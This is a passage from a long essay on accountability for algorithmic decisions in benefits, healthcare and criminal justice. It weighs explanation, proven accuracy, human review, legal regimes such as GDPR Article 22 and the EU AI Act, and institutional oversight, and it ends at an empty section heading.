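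Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want machines held to the same standard as officials. An official who refuses parole names the few considerations that mattered most and defends them briefly. She does not describe what happened in her brain, and such a description would not help anyone.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI can be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, and they may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions because people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give. A caseworker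 who says she refused a claim because of irregular earnings has some motive to treat the next such claim the same way, while a program that generates explanations has no such motive.

Both replies identify real differences, but Hill's supports the case for explanation less than it seems to. If AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways, agencies have more reason to test them widely. Hill recognises that a familiar-sounding explanation could even hide the unfamiliar part. The double-standard charge works well against the demand for a full account of a model's inner workings. It has little force against the more modest demand that an agency give a claimant reasons she can dispute, because agencies that rely on human officials commonly owe her that already.

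### A right to a better decision

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims a year, and its officials get 800 wrong where a machine would get 400 wrong. If the agency keeps its officials because claimants prefer reasons or human contact, it accepts 400 additional errors a year. The people who bear those errors never agreed to this, and they can't complain because none of them knows the machine would have decided their case correctly. London called a blanket preference for simpler medical models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something that makes up for the risk.

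The law professor Cary Coglianese makes a similar case about government in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He endorses the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal to give people a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, rather than a right to a human decision. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions in some fields.

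He would require agencies to test their systems before use and audit them repeatedly, and he accepts that people may do better in highly unusual cases and in choices between fundamental values. He and Huq count a decision as better only if it is accurate and also respects due process, privacy and equality.

These conditions make the right to the better decision easier to accept but less decisive. Someone who thinks due process includes understandable reasons could accept that right and still reject the more accurate machine. The point about who is harmed remains persuasive. Anyone who turns down a more accurate system should be able to say roughly how many extra errors this will cause, and what the people affected get in return.

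### What proof of performance requires

A developer's accuracy figure proves very little by itself. The agency that replaced its home-care points table with a model could compare the model with the officials it would replace by running it for several months without using its decisions. The model and the officials would decide the same claims, and neither would be given the other's answers. An expert panel would then review a random sample of the claims, with full files but without knowing who had decided what, and its findings would be the standard for judging both.

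The sample has to be random. If the agency counted only successful appeals as errors, it would miss everyone who was wrongly refused and gave up, and almost everyone who received money by mistake. It should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, since a system could halve total errors by making far fewer wrongful payments while refusing more people who qualify.

The next step is a prospective trial, in which the agency stops changing the model, says in advance what would count as success, and tests it on new claims. A system can look better on old data than it really is. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a 2021 investigation of a hospital model that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but relied on signs that doctors already suspected it, such as the tests they had ordered. If the agency randomly assigns some offices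 to use the model while others continue as before, it will also learn what officials do with the output. A hospital should measure whether patients recover more often, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment.

A good result supports only the use that the trial tested. London compares this to how regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, likewise calls for external validation, meaning tests in places other than those that supplied the training data.

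The model's scores should also be calibrated. If it gives each of 100 claimants an 80% chance of qualifying, about 80 of them should turn out to qualify. Officials can then identify the most uncertain predictions, those near 50%, and examine those claims themselves.

Next the agency should break down the results by group, for instance by type of disability, age and first language. This will raise a mathematical difficulty. Suppose there are two groups of 100 claimants, every claimant scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The agency approves everyone who scores 0.8.

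| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants scoring 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Claimants scoring 0.2 | 50 | 80 |
| Claimants who qualify | 50 | 32 |
| Qualifying claimants refused | 10 (20%) | 16 (50%) |

A score means the same thing in each group, yet the agency refuses a fifth of the qualifying people in group A and half of those in group B. It could lower the threshold for group B, but then it would treat people with the same score differently. Zerilli and colleagues stress that such conflicts between measures of fairness also limit human decision-makers who follow structured rules. Testing can't settle which measure matters most, so the agency has to choose and defend its choice.

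Performance can also drift after launch. A new application form, a change in the law or a recession alters the claims coming in, and the model keeps applying patterns from earlier years. Once the model decides every claim, the agency no longer has human decisions to compare it with, so the agency needs to keep sending a random sample of claims to the expert panel and report the results by group each time.

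Finally, the agency must be able to withdraw the system. It should decide before launch what error rate, overall or in any group, would lead it to do so. It also needs enough trained officials to take over. Durán and Jongsma mention the risk that hospitals which hand decisions to algorithms will stop training their staff properly, leaving the health service less resilient. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may have to keep using a system even after discovering a serious fault in it.

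### A better average and a worse-off group

The machine makes 400 errors where officials make 800, but it could still be worse than they are for some groups. Suppose the officials' errors are spread evenly across all claimants, while 300 of the machine's errors fall on 1,000 claimants whose conditions fluctuate from week to week.

| | Claims | Officials' errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
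| Fluctuating conditions | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 300 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 720 (8%) | 100 (1.1%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 400 (4%) |

Someone who cares only about the total number of errors would adopt the machine, because it makes 620 fewer errors than the officials among the majority and 220 more in the smaller group. Rejecting it to protect the smaller group would mean accepting those 620 errors among the majority, and the people who suffer them may be just as poor or ill.

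Most advocates of proven performance would not accept the machine on these terms. Ghassemi and colleagues require evidence that a system does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups, and this machine would fail that test. A right to a better decision does not settle the matter either, because the machine's decisions are better for nine in ten claimants and much worse for the rest. If each person holds the right individually, claimants with fluctuating conditions can insist that officials decide their cases, while everyone else can insist on the machine.

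If the agency can identify the group beforehand, it can send the group's 1,000 claims to officials and let the machine decide the rest. Total errors then fall to 180, with 80 in the group and 100 elsewhere, and neither the group nor other claimants are worse off than before. The agency would have to make sure the group didn't wait longer for decisions. The law may also forbid sorting claims by race or religion, and some groups can't be identified from a form.

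An advocate of explanation would say that a claimant with a fluctuating condition still needs to know why the machine refused her claim. She has good reason to ask, since nearly a third of the decisions in her group are wrong. But no single refusal letter, however clearly it gave the reasons, would have revealed that pattern. The agency would find it by counting errors in a random test of 500 claims, where it should expect about 20 errors, 15 of them among the 50 or so people in her group. Engineers would then need an explanation of what the model gets wrong about these claimants before they could fix it.

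### Missing outcomes and biased records

This testing assumes that someone can tell a right decision from a wrong one. A judge who keeps a defendant in custody never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have worked. *To explain or not to explain?* notes that in some areas of medicine, clinicians may not agree on any correct answer. Advocates of relying on performance can rightly reply that people have no proven record in such cases either. But if neither people nor AI have a proven record, the argument gives no reason to switch to AI.

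Biased records are more dangerous, because the test results may look excellent. Zerilli and colleagues discuss tools that disproportionately rate African Americans as likely to reoffend, probably because the tools learned from discriminatory policing. If developers test such a tool against later arrests by the same police, the bias in those arrests will make its predictions look correct. Similarly, an agency that used to refuse people with fluctuating conditions could train a model on those refusals, test it against other past refusals, and report high accuracy.

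The performance view's remedy is a better standard, such as the expert panel's fresh review of each file. Coglianese adds that engineers can in principle correct a machine's bias mathematically, whereas human bias is very hard to remove. Both suggestions work only if someone suspects that the record is wrong.

For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Their risk was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed urgent treatment could have put them in great danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust.

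London replied that the network correctly predicted what it had been trained to predict, which was who dies when everyone gets the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. He is right about that, but someone still had to notice that the decision called for a different prediction, and examining how a model works is one way to do so. Interpretable models and explanations are therefore useful in testing, even for people who don't think each patient needs an explanation.

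### Decisions that turn on values

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a doctor can choose a treatment from a reliable output alone. Their example is an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Doctors can therefore disagree about treatment even when the algorithm is accurate and they agree on the risk.

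Durán and Jongsma would keep a person involved in the decision and have the system present several suitable treatments, with their risks, instead of recommending one. The patient could then choose based on what matters to her. This answers much of the objection, because people would make the choice using the machine's predictions.

Holm thinks that knowing a system is very accurate is not enough when a doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In a case Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed, but her doctor can't tell her why the system expects this operation to work better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some other medical decisions.

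If the doctor can give the woman reliable figures for survival and side effects under each treatment, she can weigh the options without knowing how the system calculated those figures. A ranking alone would give her little to weigh, because the system might have ranked the treatments as if she valued a longer life above everything else.

Allocating scarce medical resources raises a further difficulty, since one patient's gain is another's loss. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts London's point that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but argues that allocation must be procedurally fair as well as accurate, and that fairness requires explainability. A patient who loses her place in a queue may reasonably want more than an assurance that the queue saves more lives on average.

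### Being right and being justified

Babic and colleagues agree that such a patient deserves an answer, but they think a justification would serve her better than an explanation. They borrow from philosophy the distinction between a motivating reason, which is what actually moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. An American appeal court usually looks for normative reasons, and doesn't try to discover whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favoured the police.

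Babic and colleagues imagine a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the factors that lowered his score would not tell him whether his place was fair. To justify it, the hospital would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients, and show that race and religion played no part. Babic and colleagues insist that people must do this reasoning, because it involves choosing between moral principles.

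They add that everyone could understand a rule that reduced a patient's chances because he drove a red sports car, but nobody should accept it. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and colleagues also prefer justifiability to transparency, but they define justifiability as an algorithm's own ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

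This improves on accuracy alone because it deals with values and with the distribution of errors. The comparison with courts is less convincing. A trial judge gives her own reasons and has to stand by them, whereas someone else must supply the reasons for an opaque model's decision afterwards. An official who has to defend a refusal can probably find something in a 300-page file that supports it. Babic and colleagues concede that people can produce false justifications, but reply that even a false one gives critics something to examine.

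A stricter procedure would help. The agency could ask an official to find sufficient legal grounds for each refusal without seeing the model's output, and to approve the claim if she found none. But she would then do most of the work of deciding, and the agency would save much less by using the model. Even a good justification might not satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, which requires firms to describe the procedure they "actually applied".

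A justification can also fail to reveal a simple mistake about an individual. Unless the hospital also showed Tom his data, he might learn that the principles behind the queue are fair but never find out that the hospital had put another patient's blood test in his file.

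## The view that a human must decide

A person who went through the file with Tom, the kidney patient, might notice that it contained someone else's blood test. Advocates of human decision-making want someone who can act on such a discovery to make each high-stakes decision, or at least to decide again if the decision subject asks. Some would insist on this even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

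### Why it might matter who decides

People can look for information that isn't in the file. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person investigated.

An official may also have discretion to respond to facts that the form doesn't cover. Suppose a claimant for the home-care allowance has seven of the eight points she needs, and the daughter who looks after her is about to move abroad. An official who hears this could make an exception, if the law allows one. This argument is weaker against a language model than against a fixed scoring tool, because a language model can read a letter about the daughter and recommend the same exception. But someone still has to decide who should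 have the authority to grant it.

Mercy differs from discretion because it means being more lenient than the rules require. For example, an agency may be entitled to recover $3,000 from a man who misreported his hours in the month his wife died, and an official may let him keep it. The agency could program its system to waive such debts after a bereavement, but then the rules would entitle him to the money. Defenders of mercy value the act of a person who could have insisted on payment and chose not to. A sceptic would prefer the programmed rule, since it also protects a man who explains himself poorly or meets an official in a bad mood. For benefits, where officials have to treat thousands of people alike, I think the sceptic has the better case. Mercy matters more in sentencing, where a judge has to consider one person's whole conduct.

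Many people also say that automated decisions violate dignity. A participant in research by Reuben Binns and colleagues complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage". Huq thinks that appealing to dignity does little to resolve the question until someone defines the word, and he cites a survey that found five different uses of "dignity" in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror or judge could one day be a defendant. A machine can't lose its liberty or its income, so it can never be in the defendant's place, and making its verdicts more accurate would not answer the argument.

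One objection is that the roles are seldom reversible in practice. A well-paid judge is unlikely to apply for Medicaid and may understand little about living on it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the judge lives under the same law as everyone else and could lose her job or fall ill. That answers the objection in principle, but it makes the benefit to a claimant rather abstract. Their argument is most persuasive for juries, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants. It also rules out nominal human involvement, since an official who confirms whatever is on the screen hasn't exercised any judgement.

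Finally, a person can answer for a decision. A claimant can ask the official who refused her claim to defend the refusal, and a manager or a court can discipline an official who acted in bad faith. Knowing this may make the official more careful. When a machine decides, responsibility may be spread among the developer, the agency that bought the system and the staff who entered the data, and each can blame the others.

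### Contesting a decision and opting out

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right. They include China, the United States, the European Union and the African Union. The paper distinguishes three rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out and have a person decide instead, and to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision altogether. Exclusion raises separate questions because it applies to everyone, whatever the individual would prefer.

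A right to contest lets the machine decide first, and officials review only the cases that people dispute. This saves work but misses many mistakes. Suppose a machine refuses 3,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and one in five of the people refused, rightly or wrongly, asks for a review. Officials then review 600 cases. Even if they correct every mistake they see, only 60 of the 300 people wrongly refused get their money. If officials had to examine every refusal before it was sent, they would see all 300 mistakes but have to review five times as many cases.

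The people who ask for a review are also unlikely to be a random fifth. Marie Noon, the former bank manager in Michigan, had an attorney and still nearly gave up. Someone with poor English or severe depression may never ask for one.

Opting out gives a person a human decision from the beginning. This would suit a claimant who knows that her condition is unusual and that standard forms describe it badly. But she has to know in advance that the agency uses a machine and guess whether an official would treat her better. If the queue for an official takes four months and the machine decides the same day, anyone short of money will choose the machine. The agency can then say that the claimant chose freely, though the agency created the delay.

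Letting people opt out of a machine's decision is easier to justify when a mistake would fall mainly on the person who opts out. A patient who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to a more accurate machine's is the one who suffers if the doctor is wrong, but a defendant seeking release may harm someone else. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that about 20% of released defendants reoffended when judges decided, and that a machine could have reduced this to 10%. If defendants could opt out of the machine, those who expected a judge to be more lenient could do so, and some would go on to harm others.

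### Europe's right not to be subject to automated decisions

Huq traces the right to a human decision in Europe to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from basing judgements of a person's conduct on automatic profiling and set a similar rule for officials. A 1995 EU directive required every member state to create a comparable right, but neither the law nor the directive had much practical effect.

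The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restated the right in Article 22. It protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect their legal position or affect them about as significantly in other ways. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

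Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee sign every refusal and then argue that the article did not apply. In guidance from 2018, European privacy regulators said that token human involvement doesn't count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank couldn't explain the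 score. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. It is less clear how strongly a bank must rely on a score, and how far the reasoning extends to a firm that calculates its own.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are permitted. Decisions outside the list would still be forbidden, so this change might matter less than it appears to. The more important change would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if one of its employees could have made the decision, which would make the contract exception much easier to use.

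National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted the changes to Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The presidency's next version to address the point in detail, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) from May, keeps the wording "right not to be subject" and the rights to human intervention and to contest. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, points out that the clarification about contracts survives only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but does not bind them as an article does. He regrets this because he considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's proposal on Article 22.

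The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and mentions no change to Article 22. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what governments want, though they had five months to revise it. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, and only then can the final negotiations begin. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

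### Review and oversight in newer laws

Britain has moved further from a prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions about people, provided they tell those people about the decisions, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, which matters for disability benefits because an agency can hardly assess a disability without health data.

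Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister can also make regulations stating that certain arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. This could give organisations certainty, but it would also let a government classify a brief check as meaningful without passing a new Act.

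Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If police or others use AI to identify people remotely from their faces, two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't give a claimant the right to demand a review, so it complements Article 22 of the GDPR. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, have been delayed until December 2027, and Barczentewicz reports that AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

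American law has developed differently. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, but held that its score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a human judge. Colorado has now passed a much broader law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions in areas including education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

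When a covered system contributes to a decision against someone in Colorado, the organisation must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct false data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". As the summary words it, the definition of the technology is broad enough that it might include conventional eligibility software like Michigan's. Enforcement is weaker, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties and, until 2030, must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any fixable violation.

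California legislators have tried to require a more demanding review for employees. Under SB 7, an employer that relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone would have needed a person to check the output and gather other relevant evidence, such as managers' evaluations and the employee's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and SB 947 revived the effort in 2026.

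### What counts as meaningful involvement

| Law | When a person must be involved | What the law or guidance expects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions to the prohibition | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data |
| UK data protection law | On request, after a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A judgement that takes account of how far profiling produced the decision |
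| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Ability to understand the system, override it and stop it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request, after an adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Reconsideration, with the developer's instructions for human review available |

EU and British privacy law have the same weakness as New Zealand's standard for benefit decisions. Their protections against automated decisions don't apply if an employee was meaningfully involved, so firms have a motive to exaggerate what their employees do.

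Colorado largely avoids this problem because its rights apply whenever a system materially influenced the decision, even if a manager also took part. An employer could still claim that nobody paid attention to the score, and a rejected applicant would struggle to disprove this because only the employer knows how it made the decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly, the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to specify what organisations must disclose after an adverse decision. Those disclosures may help applicants challenge such a claim.

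The texts cover a reviewer's powers in more detail than her working conditions. A caseworker may have full authority to overturn a refusal but only six minutes to consider it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing this by requiring "support" as well as authority, but it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload. A regulator could quite easily check time and caseload, along with how often reviewers change a decision. A rate near zero would be suspicious, though it could also mean that the system is very good.

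### Huq's case against the right

Huq examines the justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none provides a general basis for it. He first notes that people design every machine, choose its training data and set its goals. If that were enough, every machine decision would also be a human one, so the right has a distinct meaning only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. *The right to human decision* predicts that the boundary between human and machine decisions will become harder to draw as people and AI systems make more decisions together.

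Huq considers accuracy the least promising justification for requiring a human decision. American courts promise each person a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision. Where people and machines can do the same task, the machine will often make fewer mistakes. If its mistakes fall more heavily on one race, replacing it with officials may leave the same inequality and add more errors. Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up an effective tool for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of them.

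He next considers how much it matters that people take part in decisions about themselves, using the right to a lawyer in American criminal trials as a test. Most defendants let the lawyer speak for them, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal participation. If participation matters so little even there, it can hardly support a general right to a human decision.

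Huq's argument proves less than he needs. A defendant who says nothing all day still has a lawyer speaking for her to a judge and jury, who can be persuaded. The right to a lawyer shows that she may have someone else speak for her, but not that nobody has to listen. Huq also concedes in a footnote that he can't fully answer the claim that the state's legitimacy depends on hearing people in person, because he offers no complete theory of legitimacy. Many defenders of the right to a human decision believe something close to that claim.

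A claimant may also want to supply a fact the machine lacks, or to ask for an exception. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision, and a modern system could accept both. He is also unconvinced by the complaint that machines categorise people instead of treating them as individuals, and by concerns about how machine decisions shift power in society.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. Courts would enforce this right, and the decision would have to respect due process, privacy and equality. He thinks that many systems governments were using in 2020 would have failed this standard. He would also keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgement, and out of those where nothing measurable corresponds to what is being decided, such as decisions about a job in which no available figure tracks good performance.

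The exception for moral judgement is a large concession, because it covers much of sentencing and questions such as whether to waive a grieving man's debt. So Huq and his opponents may agree about many of the cases where people feel most strongly, and disagree mainly about routine decisions. He seems right that a person adds little to a routine check of income against a limit, except when something has gone wrong.

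### Failure on its own terms

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) judges the right by its own aims, which range from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He still wants people involved, but thinks the law has concentrated too much on putting someone in the loop and should find ways to involve people before, after and above it. For example, an agency might consult claimants before it buys a system, hear appeals after decisions, and give someone the power to withdraw the system.

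The record gives Adams-Prassl some support. Huq could find only one German court decision that seemed to touch on the right created by the 1995 directive, and one legal scholar called that right a "house of cards". The SCHUFA ruling suggests that such a right can have effects if courts interpret it broadly, but the ruling came more than five years after the GDPR took effect. Adams-Prassl's appeals "after the loop" would also closely resemble the right to contest. He therefore mainly disputes the belief that having a person present at the moment of decision is enough.

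### A person to take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human in the loop can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This harms the person blamed and protects the technology and its makers. The person held responsible is often the one who was nearest to the failure, even if she had little control.

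One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Many people blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them. A caseworker whose screen reads "income above limit" is in a similar position if she can't see which payments the system counted.

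The operator may bear some fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez could have done her job better, but Uber had made safety depend on one person watching attentively for hours with almost nothing to do.

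Elish's argument undermines the claim that a human decision-maker ensures accountability. If an agency can satisfy the law by having an employee sign each refusal, it also gains someone to blame. The signature might even make things worse for the claimant, since the agency could attribute a faulty system's errors to the employee's carelessness and keep using the system.

### How defenders can answer

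Defenders can accept much of this and say that it counts against review that is human in name only. Responsibility should depend on control, so an official who has the time, information and power to reach her own conclusion can fairly answer for it, but one who has none of these should not take the blame that belongs to the people who designed her job.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights applies a similar principle to companies in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It objects that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so. By that reasoning, the organisations shouldn't pass liability down to a caseworker either.

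The Joint Committee on Human Rights also lists the right to an effective remedy among the rights AI can damage, and warns that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Someone who doesn't know that a machine ranked her application has no reason to ask for a person to reconsider it. Notice that AI is involved therefore has to come before review, as it does in Colorado.

Review is a remedy only if the reviewer is informed and independent. An informed reviewer has the whole file, the claimant's account, and the developer's description of what the system tends to get wrong. An independent reviewer did not take part in the original decision and doesn't suffer at work for overturning it. She should probably form a view before looking at the machine's output, because otherwise she may only be checking whether it seems plausible. Researchers need to test whether reviewers catch more errors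 under these conditions, but the arguments from legitimacy and role-reversibility don't depend on the result.

This kind of review takes much longer than simply signing off on a decision. If each of the 600 reviews in the earlier example took three hours, the agency would need 1,800 hours of skilled work, or roughly a year of one official's time. That seems manageable for an agency handling thousands of claims. Reviewing all 3,000 refusals as thoroughly would take about five officials a year, so the agency might reasonably review every refusal only for groups in which the machine makes many mistakes.

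The timing of human review matters as much as its quality. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before stopping their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later the Court declined to extend this requirement to Social Security disability benefits, partly because those payments don't depend on financial need. An agency could voluntarily apply the *Goldberg* rule to automated decisions and keep paying until a person has heard the claimant. It would then have to recover or write off some payments to people who turned out not to qualify. The rule also wouldn't help new applicants such as Noon, who had no Medicaid payments to continue while she waited for someone to correct her case.

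## The view that institutions should carry the trust

If a state worker had corrected Marie Noon's file when she first called, she would have had her Medicaid months earlier. But any fault in the software would have remained, and the next disabled applicant with a job might have received the same refusal. Supporters of institutional oversight worry about that next applicant, so they want agencies, auditors, courts and legislatures to control a system as a whole, whatever happens in individual cases. In their view, neither a clear explanation nor a careful reviewer can make a badly chosen system acceptable, so trust should rest on the people who choose the system, test it and answer for it.

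### Answering for the choice

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, develops this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The chief attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have done better, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because their decisions put the software into use.

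Green's point goes beyond Elish's, which is about who takes the blame. Even if the detective had caught every false match, Detroit would still have been using the software almost exclusively on Black suspects, and Green thinks successful checking would have made it harder for residents to object.

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues from experiments that reviewers often can't do what these policies expect, and he found that none required an agency to test this before launch. He also sees a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, which upheld a sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so Green thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to do that.

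### Green's two stages

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must first justify the plan in writing. It starts by checking whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. If the plan passes, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests for the specific task, open access to the code and training data, and the stakes, since more serious decisions require stronger proof.

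| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

In the top left and bottom right cells, the agency may use the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows it helps. Looking up a name in a citizenship database belongs on the left of the table, and judging whether someone would otherwise be at risk of poverty belongs on the right.

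When Green wrote, government algorithms mostly followed fixed rules. Language models can respond to unusual circumstances, so the right-hand column now depends more on who should have the authority to make exceptions.

If the agency plans to combine the algorithm with human judgement, it must also show that the combination works. It might first give members of the public old home-care allowance files with scores attached, including a few wrong scores, and see how many errors they notice. This test is quick and cheap, and it shows which screen designs fail badly. The agency would then repeat it with its own caseworkers. Green would let the agency go ahead only if people decided better with the algorithm than without it and could do the checking that the plan relied on. After launch, the agency would keep recording when staff overrode the algorithm and check the overrides for racial disparities.

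In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a department that wants surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The city council then discusses the report at a public meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency did respond.

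Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that those who govern them are doing so legitimately. On this view, officials owe explanations to citizens in general as well as to the claimant. Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations and published code both leave people dependent on experts and officials, and proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power.

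One weakness of a vote is that a council could approve a machine that makes fewer errors overall but far more among people with fluctuating conditions, because those people have few votes. Green's first stage should catch this, since the tests must show that the algorithm is fair as well as accurate, but only if somebody thinks to test it on that group. Approval could also become routine if every software update needed a vote. A sensible rule would require a new vote when the system's purpose changes or its errors rise, and leave smaller changes to the agency.

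### What each claimant is owed

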